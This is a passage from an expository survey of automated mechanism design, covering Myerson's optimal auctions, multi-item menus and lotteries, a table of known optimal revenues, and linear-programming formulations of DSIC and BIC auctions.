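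They assume that the agent's payoff is linear in the designer's decision x and that the designer's payoff is concave in it, so an average of decisions is at least as good for the designer as a gamble among them. If a mechanism uses several decisions for the same reported type and recommended action, the designer can therefore replace them with their average. This leaves the agent's payoff from obeying unchanged and gives the agent less information to exploit when disobeying. The designer then needs only one decision for each pair of type and action.

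The program still contains products of two unknowns, the probability π of a recommendation and the decision x that goes with it. Gan and colleagues make the program convex by treating the product z = πx as a single unknown, then recover x by dividing z by π. Conitzer and Korzhyk's p(s₁, s₂) is a product of this kind, the probability of recommending s₂ times the probability that the leader then plays s₁.

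The division fails if π is zero and z is not. This can happen when payments are unbounded, as in some contract problems where the designer can keep improving the outcome by promising a larger payment with a smaller probability, so no exact optimum exists. In those cases the algorithm mixes in a small share of another feasible mechanism to get arbitrarily close to the optimal value.

The general optimum is thus easier to compute than many of the simpler designs studied earlier. Gan and colleagues compare three levels of freedom: one strategy for all types, one strategy for each reported type, and the full mechanism with reports and recommendations. If a problem is *APX-hard*, polynomial-time algorithms cannot get arbitrarily close to the optimum in every case unless P = NP.

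| | One strategy for all types | One strategy per reported type | Reports and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | APX-hard | APX-hard | Polynomial |
| Signalling | APX-hard | Trivial, since it reveals nothing | Polynomial |
| Stackelberg games | APX-hard | APX-hard | Polynomial |

For Stackelberg games, the two restricted designs are hard to approximate. With n types, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/n of the optimum unless P = NP. A leader whose payoffs are never negative can already secure 1/n of the optimum by picking one suitable type and playing the best strategy against it.

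In a variant of Conitzer's game, the leader gains by letting its strategy depend on the type the follower reports. With probability 0.2 the follower is the original type, with the same payoffs as before. With probability 0.8 it is a new type, which gets 1 from R and 0 from L whatever the leader does. If the leader must use one strategy for both types, its best choice is U, which earns 3 from the new type and 1 from the original type, or 2.6 on average. If the leader can ask for the type first, it can commit to playing U when the follower reports the new type and D when the follower reports the original type. The original type has no reason to lie because it gets 1 either way, by playing L against U or R against D. The new type has no reason to lie because it gets 1 from R whatever it reports. The leader then earns 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8.

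The leader's expected payoff is at most 2.8 under any mechanism. Let q be the average probability of U after a report of the new type. The leader gets at most 2 + q from that type. The familiar type could report that it is the new type and play L, which would give it q, so reporting truthfully must give it at least q. The two payoffs sum to at most 3 in every cell of the familiar game, so the leader gets at most 3 − q from the familiar type. The leader's expected payoff is therefore at most 0.8(2 + q) + 0.2(3 − q) = 2.2 + 0.6q, which is at most 2.8 because q ≤ 1.

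The designer cannot always ask for the agent's type first. An employer can offer job applicants a menu of contracts and a seller can offer buyers a menu of prices, but an airport cannot expect attackers to report their types. Security games therefore need the hard version of the problem, with one strategy for all types, and the polynomial algorithm does not apply. That algorithm also takes the designer's beliefs about types as given. If the designer can first pay for information about the agent, for instance by interviewing applicants, Gan and colleagues show that deciding what information to buy is APX-hard in general.

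A leader might also promise payments that depend on the outcome. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) give efficient algorithms for some versions of this problem and prove that others are NP-hard. Such promises would not help the leader in Conitzer's original game. The payoffs in each cell add up to at most 3, and the follower can always secure at least 1/2 by playing the best response to the leader's likelier row, so the leader cannot get more than 2.5 with or without payments.

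## Optimal auctions with known solutions

Some auction problems have known exact solutions, which designers can use without a solver and researchers can use to test one. Economists can solve every single-item auction in which the bidders' values are independent, but they have solved only a few cases with two or more items.

### One item: Myerson's derivation

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, found the revenue-maximising way to sell one item to any number of risk-neutral bidders. The bidders' values are independent. Each value v has a density f and a cumulative distribution F on an interval from a to b, and these may differ between bidders. For simplicity, suppose the seller has no use for the item.

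Take one bidder and average over the others' reports. Let Q(v) be the probability that this bidder wins after reporting v, and let U(v) be the expected gain of a truthful bidder with value v. If a bidder with value v reports s instead, they win as often and pay as much as a bidder with value s, but a win is worth v − s more to them. Truthfulness therefore requires

U(v) ≥ U(s) + (v − s)Q(s).

The same must hold with v and s exchanged, so for s < v

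(v − s)Q(s) ≤ U(v) − U(s) ≤ (v − s)Q(v).

It follows that Q(s) ≤ Q(v), so a higher value never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. Dividing by v − s and letting s approach v shows that U′(v) = Q(v), and hence U(v) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵛ Q(s) ds. The bidder's expected payment is vQ(v) − U(v), so once the seller has chosen the rule for who wins, the seller has only the constant U(a) left to choose. Participation requires U(a) ≥ 0, so the seller maximizes revenue by setting U(a) = 0.

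Two auctions with the same winners therefore earn the same expected revenue if the lowest type gains nothing in either. For example, when two bidders have independent values uniform on [0,1], the bidder with the higher value wins both the first-price and the second-price auction. In the first-price auction, the winner pays half of the higher value. The higher value averages 2/3, so expected revenue is 1/3. In the second-price auction, the winner pays the lower value, which also averages 1/3.

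The next step is to average the payment vQ(v) − ∫Q(s)ds over v. Integration by parts removes the inner integral. Each Q(s) counts against the seller once for every value above s, which gives it a total weight of 1 − F(s). The bidder's expected payment is therefore

∫ Q(v) [v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)] f(v) dv.

The bracketed term is the bidder's *virtual value*. If the seller lets a bidder with value v win more often, it can charge v for the extra chance. But every bidder with a higher value could then claim to have value v, so the seller must leave them more surplus to make them bid truthfully. The correction (1 − F)/f is the ratio of the bidders with higher values, who gain this surplus, to the bidders with value v, who pay for the extra chance.

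Expected revenue is thus the expected virtual value of the winner, an expression that no longer contains the payments. The seller maximizes revenue by giving the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeping it if all the virtual values are negative. This rule is truthful if each virtual value rises with v, a condition called *regularity*. The winner pays the lowest value they could have reported and still won.

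A bidder cannot influence that price, so the auction is DSIC, although Myerson required only that truth-telling be best on average. For a single item, the stronger requirement therefore does not reduce the seller's revenue. Bidders also stay truthful if the seller's prior is wrong, though the seller then earns less than the best auction would bring in.

For the uniform prior on [0,1], the virtual value is v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1, which is negative below 1/2. For any number of bidders, the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a *reserve price* of 1/2, the least the seller will accept. With two bidders, its expected revenue is 5/12, compared with 1/3 without a reserve. Both values fall below 1/2 with probability 1/4, and the seller then loses a sale that would have brought 1/6 on average. Exactly one value exceeds 1/2 with probability 1/2, and the seller then collects 1/2 instead of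 an average of 1/4. The reserve therefore raises expected revenue by 1/8 − 1/24 = 1/12.

When bidders' values have different distributions, the bidder with the highest value may not win the optimal auction. Suppose bidder A's value is uniform on [0,1] and bidder B's is uniform on [0,2], so their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. If A's value is 0.8 and B's is 1.2, A wins because its virtual value is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, and A pays 0.7. Favouring the weaker bidder makes it riskier for the stronger one to understate a high value.

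### Ironing

Without regularity, the rule may favour a lower value over a higher one, and then it is not truthful. Suppose each bidder's value is 4 with probability 1/2, 5 with probability 1/4 and 10 with probability 1/4. With finitely many values, the correction subtracted from each value is the gap to the next value, times the probability of a higher value, divided by the probability of this one. The virtual values are therefore 4 − 1 = 3, 5 − 5 = 0 and 10. An auction that allocated by virtual value would rank a bidder with value 4 above one with value 5, so the bidder with value 5 would report 4.

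Myerson's remedy, now called *ironing*, replaces the out-of-order virtual values with their probability-weighted average. Here 3 and 0 both become 2. Bidders with values 4 and 5 now tie, and the seller tosses a coin between them. The seller loses no revenue by doing this, because a truthful auction cannot favour the bidder with value 4 and so can do no better than treat the two alike. In the continuous case, Myerson plots the running total of the virtual value against F(v), takes the highest convex curve that never rises above the plot, and uses its slope as the ironed virtual value.

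With two such bidders, the highest ironed value is 10 with probability 7/16 and 2 otherwise, so the optimal auction earns 5.5 on average, compared with about 4.56 for a plain second-price auction. In the optimal auction, a bidder who reports 10 against a lower report pays 7. Their gain of 3 equals the expected gain from reporting 4 and having an even chance of buying at 4.

### Correlated values

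The derivation assumes that bidders' values are independent, so a bidder faces the same distribution of rivals' values whatever their own value. Myerson gives an example with correlated values, in which two bidders each value an item at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and they differ with probability 1/3.

The seller sells to a bidder with the highest report, at a price equal to that report, and breaks ties at random. Anyone who reports 10 must also accept a side bet in which they pay 30 if the rival reports 100 and receive 15 if the rival reports 10. A bidder with value 10 thinks the rival also has 10 with probability 2/3, so the bet breaks even on average. A bidder with value 100 who reports 10 would have one chance in six of buying at 10, for an expected gain of 15. But this bidder thinks the rival has 100 with probability 2/3, so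 the bet costs them 15 on average, which cancels the gain from lying. The seller collects 70 on average, the whole expected value of the item. If the seller may never pay a bidder, the seller can earn at most 66⅔.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1985 and 1988 that, with finitely many types, the seller can take the whole surplus if no type's beliefs about the other bidders are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs, a condition called *convex independence*. With independent values, all types of a bidder hold the same beliefs, so no bet can separate them. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) recounts Preston McAfee and Philip Reny's proof that, with infinitely many types, a similar condition lets the seller leave each bidder an arbitrarily small surplus, though not always exactly zero.

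Few people regard such auctions as practical. According to *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014), critics blame the assumptions that bidders are risk neutral and that both they and the seller know the distribution exactly. In Myerson's example, a bidder with value 10 who thought that the rival had 10 with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3 would expect to lose 3 on the bet and would stay away. The scheme also has another equilibrium, in which both bidders always report 10 and the seller pays them. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) extends convex independence to agents who hold a set of possible beliefs, and full extraction is still possible if these sets satisfy the extended condition.

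Side bets violate ex post individual rationality because a truthful bidder may pay 30 and get nothing. A solver given a correlated prior and only the average participation constraint can therefore return a scheme with side bets, which is optimal for the problem as posed.

### Why several items are harder

With one item, the seller knows in advance that the lie to guard against is a slight understatement of the value. The integral of Q adds up the cost of preventing these small lies. With two items, a buyer's type is a point in a square, and the buyer might understate the value of one or both items, or understate one and overstate the other. Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka (2025) explain in *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* that the seller does not know beforehand in which direction the truthfulness constraints will bind.

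*Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions* (Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias, 2014) describes the same obstacle in terms of the buyer's utility function. In a truthful mechanism, the probability of receiving each item is the partial derivative of the buyer's utility with respect to the value of that item. With one item, Myerson could choose the winning probability separately for each type and check afterwards that it was increasing. With two items, the two probabilities must be partial derivatives of the same convex function. So if a higher value for item 2 makes the buyer more likely to get item 1, a higher value for item 1 must make the buyer more likely to get item 2, at the same rate.

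### One additive buyer and two uniform items

The simplest case is a single *additive* buyer, who values a set of items at the sum of their values, and two items with independent values uniform on [0,1]. Selling each item separately at Myerson's price of 1/2 earns 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. Selling the items only as a pair, at a price P of at most 1, earns P(1 − P²/2). The best price, √(2/3) or about 0.816, earns about 0.544.

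The optimal mechanism, which Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent found in 2006, combines the two in a *menu*, a list of options from which the buyer picks. Each item costs 2/3 on its own, and the two together cost (4 − √2)/3, about 0.862. The menu's expected revenue is about 0.549. The buyer buys both items with probability 0.54, one item with probability 0.13 and nothing with probability 1/3.

The optimal prices can be found by changing a price slightly and setting the resulting change in revenue to zero. Let p be the price of either item alone and P the price of both. A buyer takes only item 1 if its value is at least p and the value of item 2 is at most P − p. Suppose the seller raises the price of item 1 slightly. Per unit of price increase, and after dividing by P − p, the seller gains 1 − p from buyers who still take only item 1, loses p from those who stop buying, and gains 1 − p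 from those who switch to the pair. The total is 2 − 3p, which is zero at p = 2/3.

Let N be the probability that the buyer takes nothing. If the seller raises all three prices together by a small amount, then per unit of increase she gains 1 − N from those who still buy and loses 2N from lost sales along the border of the no-purchase region. The gain and loss are equal at the optimum, so N = 1/3. The no-purchase region is a square of side p with a corner cut off, and its area is p² − (2p − P)²/2. Setting this to 1/3 with p = 2/3 gives P = (4 − √2)/3.

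This argument compares only menus of the same form, and a stranger mechanism might do better. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias rule that out by duality. For one item, the seller's revenue is u(1) − 2∫u. Take any non-negative function z that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 with slope at most 2. Since u is non-negative with slope at most 1,

u(1) = ∫(zu)′ = ∫z′u + ∫zu′ ≤ 2∫u + ∫z,

so revenue is at most the area under z. The smallest area comes from a z that stays at 0 until 1/2 and then climbs as steeply as allowed. That area is 1/4, which is exactly what the price of 1/2 earns.

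For two items there is one such function for each item, and their slopes may add up to at most 3. Either function alone could stay flat until 2/3 and then rise with slope 3, but in the corner where both values exceed 2/3, the slopes would add up to 6. The functions must therefore also rise over an additional region with the same area as the corner, 1/9. This region is a triangle next to the corner whose third side lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = P, and setting its area to 1/9 gives the same P as before.

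Manelli and Vincent also solved the case of three items. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias proved that a pricing rule is optimal for up to six. With m items, the rule sets the price of r items so that a buyer who values the other items at zero buys nothing with probability 1 − r/(m + 1). For three items, the prices are 0.75 for one, about 1.146 for two and about 1.226 for all three, and the expected revenue is about 0.875. With five items, the price for four exceeds the price for all five, so nobody buys exactly four. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias conjecture that the rule is optimal for any number of items. *Generalized permutahedra and optimal auctions* (2021) notes that their definition leaves it unclear whether such an auction exists for every number of items.

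### Lotteries and long menus

Shifting or stretching the uniform distributions changes the best menu. Thirumulanathan, Sundaresan and Narahari (2016), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Two Items to a Single Buyer*, solved the two-item problem for values uniform on any rectangle. They found that the best menu takes one of eight forms, each with at most four options, some of which are lotteries.

*Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2014) gives an example in which the optimal menu includes a lottery. The buyer's value for item 1 is uniform on [4,16] and for item 2 uniform on [4,7]. The optimal menu offers both items for 12, or item 2 plus a 50 per cent chance of item 1 for 8. It earns 88/9, about 9.78, while the best menu that offers only item 2 and the pair earns about 9.70. The lottery attracts buyers with a modest value for item 1, while those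 who value it highly still buy both items. A buyer who values item 1 at 16 would save 4 by taking the lottery but lose 8 in expected value.

Lotteries are not confined to odd cases. Daskalakis and colleagues credit several teams, including Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan, with showing that a seller may need them to maximize revenue. Some priors require infinitely many. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) credits Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos with discovering in 2013 that an optimal menu can need a continuum of lotteries, even for one additive buyer. Hart and Philip Reny found that making the buyer's values stochastically higher can lower the optimal revenue, which cannot happen with one item.

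The form of the optimal auction can depend on the number of items, even when the prior has the same shape. For values uniform on [c, c+1], Daskalakis and colleagues proved that selling only the full bundle is optimal when c is large enough for the given number of items. But if c is fixed and the number of items grows, selling only the bundle eventually stops being optimal.

A seller willing to accept less than the optimal revenue can use simpler mechanisms. Hart and Nisan showed that neither separate prices nor a single bundle price alone can guarantee more than a vanishing share of optimal revenue. Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues (2014), in *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer*, proved that the better of the two always earns at least a constant fraction of it when item values are independent. This guarantee is useful to sellers but of little help in testing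 a solver, which requires the exact optimal revenue.

### Several bidders and several items

With more than one bidder, the menus offered to the bidders must be compatible, because an item sold to one is not available to another. Yao (2016), in *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction*, gave the first general formulas for a multi-bidder case, with two items and any number of additive bidders. Each bidder's value for each item is drawn independently from the same distribution over two numbers, one low and one high.

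Suppose two bidders have additive values for two items, and each value is independently 1 or 2 with equal probability. Selling the items separately earns an expected revenue of 3, and selling only the pair at a price of 3 earns 45/16, or about 2.81. The best DSIC auction earns 25/8, or 3.125. It offers a bidder the pair for 3 if the other bidder reports 1 for both items, and otherwise offers each item separately for 2.

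The best BIC auction earns 51/16, or 3.1875, which is 2 per cent more than the best DSIC auction. The difference comes from cases where both bidders value the same item at 1 and the other at 2, which happens with probability 1/8. The seller could sell the item they both value at 1 for that price and gain 1/8 on average. But this would tempt a bidder who values both items at 2 to report 1 for one of them, so the seller must give such bidders a gain for reporting truthfully. Under DSIC, this gain must be 1/2 whenever the rival values exactly one item at 2, which costs the seller 1/8 on average and cancels the benefit. Under BIC, the bidder must choose which item to understate without knowing which one the rival values at 2, so the lie is profitable only half the time. The seller can then offer half as much, which leaves a profit of 1/16.

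Yao proved that the optimal DSIC and BIC auctions yield the same revenue exactly when selling the items separately is optimal. In this example, that happens when the high value is at least three times the low one. *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (2025) derives the optimal BIC auction for a related case in which the two items have different probabilities of a high value. This auction takes a different form in each of seven parameter regions.

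Liu and colleagues extended the DSIC solution to any number of bidders and items, again with two possible values. If any bidder reports a high value for an item, the seller can sell it at that value. The seller allocates all the remaining items to the bidder with the most *exclusive* items (those that only this bidder reports high), if the resulting virtual value is positive. This auction is deterministic, and no randomized DSIC auction earns more revenue.

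But the approach does not extend to longer lists of values. Liu and colleagues proved that computing the optimal revenue is #P-hard when the number of possible values is part of the input. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a typical NP problem. The result holds even for a single buyer with many items, and for two items with many bidders.

*Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (Okada and Mikami, November 2026) gave the first closed-form optimal auction for several additive bidders with independent, identically distributed continuous values. It covers values uniform on [c, c+1] when c is at least 91/15, about 6.07. A bidder can buy one item for the rival's value of it plus 1/3, or both for the rival's total. The items therefore go to different bidders only if each winner values their item over 1/3 more than the rival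 does. The seller also sets a reserve price on the pair, slightly above 2c. At c = 10 the auction earns about 20.786, compared with 20.667 from two separate second-price auctions, and the reserve adds only about 0.00001. Okada and Mikami also checked the main theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

The optimal DSIC auction is still unknown for the most obvious case, two bidders and two items with values uniform on [0,1]. Okada and Mikami report that the best auction found so far earns about 0.876 and that no auction can earn more than 0.892.

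### Test cases

Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, used two of these solutions to check a method for computing upper bounds on revenue. The method recovered Yao's optimum exactly and came within 0.6 per cent of Manelli and Vincent's. A solver whose revenue exceeds the figure listed here has broken a constraint or changed the prior, for example by rounding values to a grid. Values are independent unless the table states otherwise, and the unit-demand buyer wants only one item.

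| Setting | Optimal rule | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, one item, uniform on [0,1] | Price of 1/2 | 0.25 | Myerson |
| Two bidders, one item, uniform on [0,1] | Second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 | 5/12 ≈ 0.417 | Myerson |
| Two bidders, one item, values 4, 5, 10 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 10 beats the rest; 4 and 5 tie | 5.5 | Myerson's ironing |
| Two bidders, one item, correlated values of 10 or 100 as above | Sale at the highest report, plus side bets (BIC, average participation only) | 70 | Myerson |
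| One additive buyer, two items, uniform on [0,1] | 2/3 for one, (4 − √2)/3 for both | ≈ 0.549 | Manelli and Vincent |
| One additive buyer, three items, uniform on [0,1] | 0.75 for one, 1.146 for two, 1.226 for three | ≈ 0.875 | Manelli and Vincent; Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias |
| One additive buyer, two items, uniform on [4,16] and [4,7] | 12 for both; 8 for item 2 and half a chance of item 1 | 88/9 ≈ 9.778 | Daskalakis and colleagues |
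| One unit-demand buyer, two items, uniform on [0,1] | 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 for either item | ≈ 0.385 | Hashimoto and colleagues |
| Two additive bidders, two items, values 1 or 2 with equal probability | DSIC: the pair for 3 if the rival reports 1 for both, otherwise 2 per item | 25/8 = 3.125 | Yao |
| The same, under BIC | Also sells an item that both value at 1 if both value the other at 2 | 51/16 ≈ 3.188 | Yao |
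| Two additive bidders, two items, uniform on [10,11] | DSIC: rival's value plus 1/3 for one item, rival's total for both, with a reserve on the pair | ≈ 20.786 | Okada and Mikami |

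## Computing an auction by linear programming

In most settings, there is no known formula for the optimal auction. But if each bidder has a short list of possible types, a designer can still find the optimum exactly by writing the problem as a linear program and giving it to a standard solver.

### Writing the program

Take n additive bidders and m items. A type is now a list of values, one per item, and a *profile* v is a combination of one type for each bidder. For every profile, the program has an unknown xᵢⱼ(v), the probability that bidder i gets item j, and an unknown pᵢ(v), the payment of bidder i. With f(v) for the probability of the profile, the program for the best DSIC auction is:

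maximise Σ f(v) pᵢ(v) over all profiles and bidders

subject to, for every bidder i, every profile v and every other type vᵢ′ that the bidder could report,

Σⱼ xᵢⱼ(v) vᵢⱼ − pᵢ(v) ≥ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ(v′) vᵢⱼ − pᵢ(v′),

where v′ is the same profile except that bidder i reports vᵢ′,

Σⱼ xᵢⱼ(v) vᵢⱼ − pᵢ(v) ≥ 0 for every bidder and profile,

and the probabilities for each item are non-negative and add up to at most 1.

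The true value vᵢⱼ appears on both sides of the truth constraint because lying changes what a bidder gets but not how much they value it. These values are known numbers, so every line of the program is linear in the unknowns. Jiang and colleagues treat not participating as one more report, under which the bidder always gets no items and pays nothing, so the participation constraints become truth constraints like the others.

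If bidders are not additive, the designer needs one probability for each complete outcome instead of one for each item. With two bidders and two items, there are nine outcomes, since each item can go to either bidder or to nobody. In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) writes the program in this general form, which also covers choices that don't involve sales.

The payments are averages. If the solver returns a payment of 1 for a one-half chance of winning an item, the seller can instead charge 2 if the bidder wins and nothing otherwise, and a risk-neutral bidder will be indifferent.

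### Two items worth 1 or 2

*Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items* (Hart and Nisan, 2012) opens with an example small enough to write out. One additive buyer faces two items, each independently worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. The buyer has four equally likely types, so the program has 8 allocation probabilities and 4 payments. Each type could claim to be any of the other three, which gives 12 truthfulness constraints, and there are 4 participation constraints, one per type.

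For example, let q₁ and q₂ be the chances of getting each item. A buyer of type (1,2) must not gain by claiming to be (1,1):

q₁(1,2) + 2q₂(1,2) − p(1,2) ≥ q₁(1,1) + 2q₂(1,1) − p(1,1).

The optimal solution is:

| Type | Chance of item 1 | Chance of item 2 | Payment | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,2) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (2,1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (2,2) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

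The seller offers the two items only as a pair, at a price of 3. Three of the four types buy the pair, so expected revenue is 9/4. Selling the items separately earns 2, because each item earns 1 on average whether it is priced at 1 and always sells or priced at 2 and sells half the time.

A check by hand shows that the mechanism satisfies all 12 truth constraints. Type (1,1) would lose 1 by claiming to be any other type. Types (1,2) and (2,1) gain 0 whatever they report. Type (2,2) gains 1 by reporting truthfully or by claiming to be (1,2) or (2,1), and 0 by claiming to be (1,1). A dual certificate proves that no other mechanism earns more than 9/4.

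Offering type (1,1) a small chance of getting both items would lower revenue. Suppose the seller charged 2ε for a chance ε of getting both. Type (1,2) values that offer at 3ε and would gain ε by taking it, so the seller would have to cut the price of the pair to 3 − ε. Three types would then pay ε less and one type 2ε more, so the seller would lose ε/4 on average.

Types (1,2) and (2,1) are indifferent between buying the pair and buying nothing, and the program resolves such ties in the seller's favour. Hart and Nisan point out that a seller can always ensure this outcome by giving a small proportional discount on all payments. At a price of 2.99, no type is indifferent and the seller earns 2.2425.

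The form of the best menu depends on the distribution of the buyer's values. If each of two items is worth 0 or 1 with equal chance, selling them separately earns 1 and selling only the bundle earns 3/4. If the values are 0, 1 and 2 with equal chance, the optimal menu charges 2 for either item and 3 for both. It earns 13/9, compared with 4/3 from separate prices or from the bundle alone. If the values are 1, 2 and 4 with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, the only optimal menu offers a 1/2 chance of getting whichever item the buyer chooses for 1, and both items for 4. It earns about 3.39, while separate prices earn at most 3.33. A solver finds each of these menus immediately. For a single buyer, Hart and Nisan see the difficulty as understanding the solutions rather than computing them.

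### Choosing between DSIC and BIC

With several bidders, the designer must choose between dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC) and Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC). The BIC program averages both sides of each truthfulness constraint over the other bidders' types, weighted by their probabilities, so each bidder has one constraint for each pair of true and reported types.

A DSIC mechanism needs no assumption about the players' beliefs, and Conitzer and Sandholm add that each player does best to be truthful even if others lie, perhaps out of irrationality. A BIC mechanism has neither advantage, but its constraints are averages of the DSIC ones and therefore weaker, so the best BIC mechanism is always at least as good for the designer. In Yao's two-bidder example, it earned 2 per cent more than the best DSIC mechanism.

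Conitzer (2006), in the dissertation *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, gives an example where the choice between DSIC and BIC affects whether a bridge gets built. The bridge costs 6, and two people must pay for it themselves. The first values it at 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise at 1. The second values it at 11 with probability 0.4 and otherwise at 2. Under DSIC, the best mechanism builds the bridge only two-thirds of the time when the values are 1 and 11, although it is worth building. Under BIC, the solver found a mechanism that builds the bridge whenever it is worth the cost and leaves no money over, although no general mechanism can guarantee this for every set of values.

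In the BIC mechanism for the bridge, the second person's incentive to tell the truth depends on their beliefs about the first. If the second person values the bridge at 11, they expect to gain 5.4 whether they report 11 or 2. If they thought the first person had the high value with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6, they would expect to gain about 5.5 from reporting 11 and 6.3 from reporting 2. A designer who is unsure of the prior, or of what the players believe about it, has good reason to accept the lower return from DSIC.

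### Lotteries make design easier

The polynomial-time guarantee for a fixed number of players depends on allowing lotteries. A designer who wants a *deterministic* mechanism, in which every probability is 0 or 1, has to solve a mixed-integer program. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Self-interested Automated Mechanism Design and Implications for Optimal Combinatorial Auctions* that finding the deterministic mechanism with the highest revenue is NP-complete, even for a single buyer whose types are all equally likely.

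Their proof can be told as a story about a shop that sells several goods, each in red and in blue, to one buyer. The buyer wants a single item and has one of 100 equally likely types. An easygoing type wants one particular good and would pay 100 for it in either colour. A fussy type would pay 101 for any item on its list, such as the red lamp or the blue chair, or for a special item that no other type wants. The list never includes both colours of the same good.

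The seller must sell to every easygoing type, because each is worth 100 and all the fussy types together offer less than 100 in extra revenue. So the seller must pick a colour of each good to sell for 100. If the seller offers the lamp in red, every fussy type with the red lamp on their list can buy it for 100 and will not pay 101 for the special item. The seller therefore wants the choice of colours that satisfies as few fussy types as possible. This is the minimum satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. The goods are the variables, the colours are the values true and false, and the lists are the clauses.

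A lottery removes the difficulty. The seller offers the lamp for 100 and chooses its colour by a coin toss. The easygoing type does not care about the colour. A fussy type who wants only the red lamp values this offer at 50.5, so prefers to pay 101 for the special item. The seller collects every type's full value without searching through combinations of colours.

Conitzer's dissertation includes an example in which a solver found a lottery of this kind. A buyer wants only item A with probability 0.3 and only item B with probability 0.3, and would pay 1 for the wanted item. With probability 0.4 the buyer is flexible and would pay 0.75 for either item. The best deterministic mechanism earns 0.825. The best mechanism with lotteries earns 0.9, the buyer's whole expected value, by charging the flexible type 0.75 for a lottery that gives A with probability 0.75 and B otherwise. Any probability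 of A between 1/4 and 3/4 would earn the same, because the other types would still gain nothing by choosing the lottery. Solvers tend to return extreme solutions like this one when several are optimal.

In many real applications, according to Conitzer, people would not accept a randomised mechanism, so the designer needs a deterministic one. If the goal is total welfare and the designer does not mind where the payments go, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism is optimal and runs in polynomial time. Without payments, finding the deterministic mechanism that maximises welfare is NP-hard. Conitzer asks whether a polynomial-time method exists when payments are possible but must add up to zero, and the question is still open.

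### The first computed designs

According to Conitzer's dissertation, Conitzer and Sandholm first tried their solver on a problem with a known answer. Two bidders had values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for one item, all equally likely. The auction it produced kept the item if both values were below 0.5 and otherwise sold it to the higher bidder, which matches Myerson's auction with its reserve price of 1/2. The solver found this solution for one set of numbers without deriving the general rule. The optimal revenue in this example is exactly 0.5, compared with 5/12 for values spread evenly over [0,1].

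They then ran it on an auction that had no known solution at the time. Two bidders each value two items at 1 or 2, as in the example that Yao later solved, but a bidder who values both at 2 gets a bonus of 2 for winning both. The items are worth 4.375 on average to whoever values them most. The computed BIC auction earns 3.9375, compared with less than 2.7 for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. The computed auction often withholds an item that neither bidder values highly, but any item it sells goes to a bidder who values it most. Bidders keep a surplus of only 1/16 on average. A larger auction, with three bidders, two items and eight types per bidder, has 512 profiles and took 5.9 seconds to solve.

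The solver also designed other settlements for the divorcing couple. With lotteries, the best BIC rule burned the painting in only 45 per cent of the cases where both spouses reported strong attachment, and average total utility rose from about 32.5 to about 35.1. Once the arbitrator could also charge the spouses, even the DSIC rule did better. Under this rule, the wife gets the painting and pays 2 if she reports strong attachment, and otherwise the husband gets it. Average total utility after her payment is about 36.9, close to the 37.3 that an arbitrator who knew the types could reach.

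Under the computed rule that maximises fees, the arbitrator burns the painting when both spouses report weak attachment and pays each of them 10 in compensation. The arbitrator then earns 23.2 on average. If the husband instead got the painting for 2 in those cases, a strongly attached husband could claim to be weakly attached and pay 2 instead of 100, and the arbitrator would earn only 21.6.

### How the program grows

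With k possible values per item, n bidders and m items, there are k^(nm) profiles. Ten values, two bidders and two items give 100 types per bidder and 10,000 profiles. Each profile has four allocation probabilities and two payments, so there are 60,000 unknowns. In each profile, each bidder could misreport in 99 ways, so the DSIC program has about two million truthfulness constraints. Adding either a third bidder or a third item would raise the number of profiles to a million, but the third bidder would give 297 million truthfulness constraints and the third item nearly two billion.

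If the bidders are identical and the items are identical, the designer can consider only auctions that treat bidders alike and items alike, because averaging an optimal auction over all ways of swapping bidders and swapping items gives another optimal auction. This shrinks the two-by-two program to just over a quarter of its size but leaves the exponent unchanged. Jiang and colleagues solved the two-by-two DSIC program exactly for grids of up to ten values per item and found it intractable for grids of twelve or more.

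The BIC program has as many unknowns but far fewer constraints, 19,800 truth constraints instead of about two million in the ten-value case. Conitzer also measured run times on random problems with four outcomes and four types per player, without payments:

| Five players | DSIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries allowed | 48 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Deterministic | 710 seconds | 10 seconds |

Even the BIC program with lotteries exceeded the memory limit at eight players. Maximising payments was harder than maximising welfare. For four players, the solver had not found the best deterministic DSIC mechanism after six hours.

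### The cost of rounding

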